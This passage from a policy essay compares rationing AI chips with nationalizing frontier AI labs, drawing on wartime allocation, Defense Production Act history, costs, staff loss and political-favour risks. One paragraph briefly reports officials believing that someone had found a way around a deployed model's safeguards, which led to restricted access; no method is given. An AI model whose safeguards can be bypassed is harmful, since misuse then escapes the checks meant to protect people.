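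Allocation could probably replace nationalization most effectively in security, provided that chips came with security requirements. Rationing alone would not protect model weights, because a thief needs only a copy of the file. The Diffusion Rule tied chip access to security requirements, which was one of the things CSIS objected to. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes an exchange that involves neither allotments nor state ownership. The government would help finance power plants and speed up permits, and AI companies would commit to protecting their technology from foreign adversaries. A state-owned laboratory would need the same guards, staff checks and secure networks, and the government would have to pay for them.

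The wartime evidence favours public ownership over allocation as a way to limit private power, though ownership of factories rather than firms. The Controlled Materials Plan sent metal to whoever held the contracts. Alcoa lost its monopoly because the government lent money to a competitor and later leased or sold government-owned plants to Reynolds and Kaiser. The nearest equivalent today would be Dodge's public cloud, which is meant to reduce a few companies' control of computing. Ordinary chip allotments might well strengthen that control, since officials would rely on records of past use.

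Allotments would not share out the profits either. During the war, Congress used a tax for that. Trump has suggested that the government might take stakes in AI companies, as it did in Intel. It invested $8.9 billion there for about 9.9 percent of the shares, without a board seat. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in the autumn. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing, defence contracts or chip access, which would combine allocation with a little ownership.

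But Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that shareholding ties the public interest to corporate profit. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI, any safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $7 billion. Officials who only allocated chip-hours would not have that financial reason to hesitate over safety decisions.

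Allotments are least useful for controlling what models do. The same chips can train a model that refuses to help with surveillance or one that does not. *The Cairo Review* describes a dispute in 2026 over Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials, reportedly alerted by Amazon's cloud division, believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the government had access to it restricted for a time. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The article concludes that the contest is now over who has the authority to release a model, since the government intervened without owning the company or rationing its chips.

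Lawfare, a legal site, notes that the Defense Production Act's allocation power goes much further than routine priority orders, but no court has decided whether it covers a model's rules of behaviour. A threat to withhold chips would also be weak if the Pentagon was using the company's model, because it would gain little by carrying out the threat.

State ownership would give the government final authority over AI developers, but the government would still have to decide what rules to write. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay objected that the present administration would not run the companies for the public good. The same objection applies to a committee that allocates chips, though the committee would control much less.

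### What each would cost

The most obvious difference between allocation and nationalization is compensation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to the Common Dreams article. Buying both Anthropic and OpenAI at such valuations would cost about $3.4 trillion. Schneier and Sanders would avoid most of that cost by waiting for the companies to collapse.

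The government would probably owe nothing for an allotment, but others would lose money. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and it cannot cancel about 80 percent of that, or $414 billion. If a committee halved its computing, the company might still owe most of the $414 billion, with far less revenue to pay it. The law might excuse some of that debt, but the cloud companies would then bear the loss. A deep enough cut could bankrupt a developer, causing the kind of collapse in which Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in.

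Nationalization carries a greater risk of losing staff than chip allocation, which leaves researchers where they are. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how people carry in their heads. *The Cairo Review* sees this as a reason for Beijing to be careful, since a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to computing. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. If many left, the government would own offices, contracts and a model that lost its value within months.

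Political favour is a danger under both nationalization and allocation. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that companies under state control would concentrate on pleasing politicians to keep their protection and contracts. The argument is against nationalization, but a committee that handed out scarce chips every quarter would give companies the same incentive. Trump has already phoned into an Nvidia board meeting to press for Jensen Huang's return as chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. A president could use chip allotments to put that kind of pressure on any developer, and the public would find it hard to tell a punishment from an ordinary cut.

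The Defense Production Act's record gives this worry some support. Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (2025) warns that without a clear plan the Act could become a programme that benefits particular companies without strengthening the defence industry, and notes that nobody has comprehensively studied the Act's effects. Senator Phil Gramm once called it the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". These critics, like Grabow of the Cato Institute, are mostly looking at subsidies under Title III, but rationing under Title I would give officials more to hand out.

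In principle, allotments are easier to end than ownership. The Controlled Materials Plan stopped when the war did, while the government took until the mid-1950s to sell its rubber plants and still owns the aircraft factory in Fort Worth. But the power to allot lasts longer than any one scheme, and its scope tends to grow. Congress first defined national defence in the Act mainly in terms of the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid, then added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Easy reversal is a drawback for anyone who wants a lasting limit on AI, because the next committee could lift the limit in a single quarter.

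The effects on investment would be harder to reverse. CNAS recalls that car makers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When demand for cars returned, unfinished vehicles sat on factory lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and the industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. If Washington cut orders for AI chips sharply, TSMC and the memory makers would probably also give capacity to other customers and delay new factories. People who want AI to slow down might welcome that, but the universities and laboratories hoping for allotments would have fewer chips to share.

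### How quickly either could start

The WPB took eight months to make the Controlled Materials Plan compulsory after announcing it, even though it already had a statute, a large staff and a year's experience with failed schemes. Schneier and Sanders point out that a leading AI model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. A chip committee that took as long as the WPB might therefore begin by allocating chip hours according to claims for models that developers had already replaced.

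Other tools work faster. A supplier must answer an ordinary rated order within 15 working days. The November 2026 rule on remote access took effect three days after the Commerce Department released it, although existing data centres had longer to comply. But the department was extending controls it already ran, which is easier than building a committee, and the Diffusion Rule went unenforced for almost two years.

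Nationalization could be very quick or very slow. Truman took over the steel mills in a day, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. According to *The Cairo Review*, a direct takeover of an AI company would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that the government could not resolve quickly. If Congress passed a law first, the owners would have fewer grounds to challenge the takeover in court, but they would also have months to move staff and assets.

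Officials could set up an allotment scheme faster by preparing for it in advance, as Baker advises. They would need a register of large clusters, an agreed way to count each model of chip, and a list of who uses the clusters now. In 1942 the WPB could draw on the reports that factories filed under the Production Requirements Plan. The government seems to have no comparable record of American clusters, because Trump revoked the order that would have required companies to report them.
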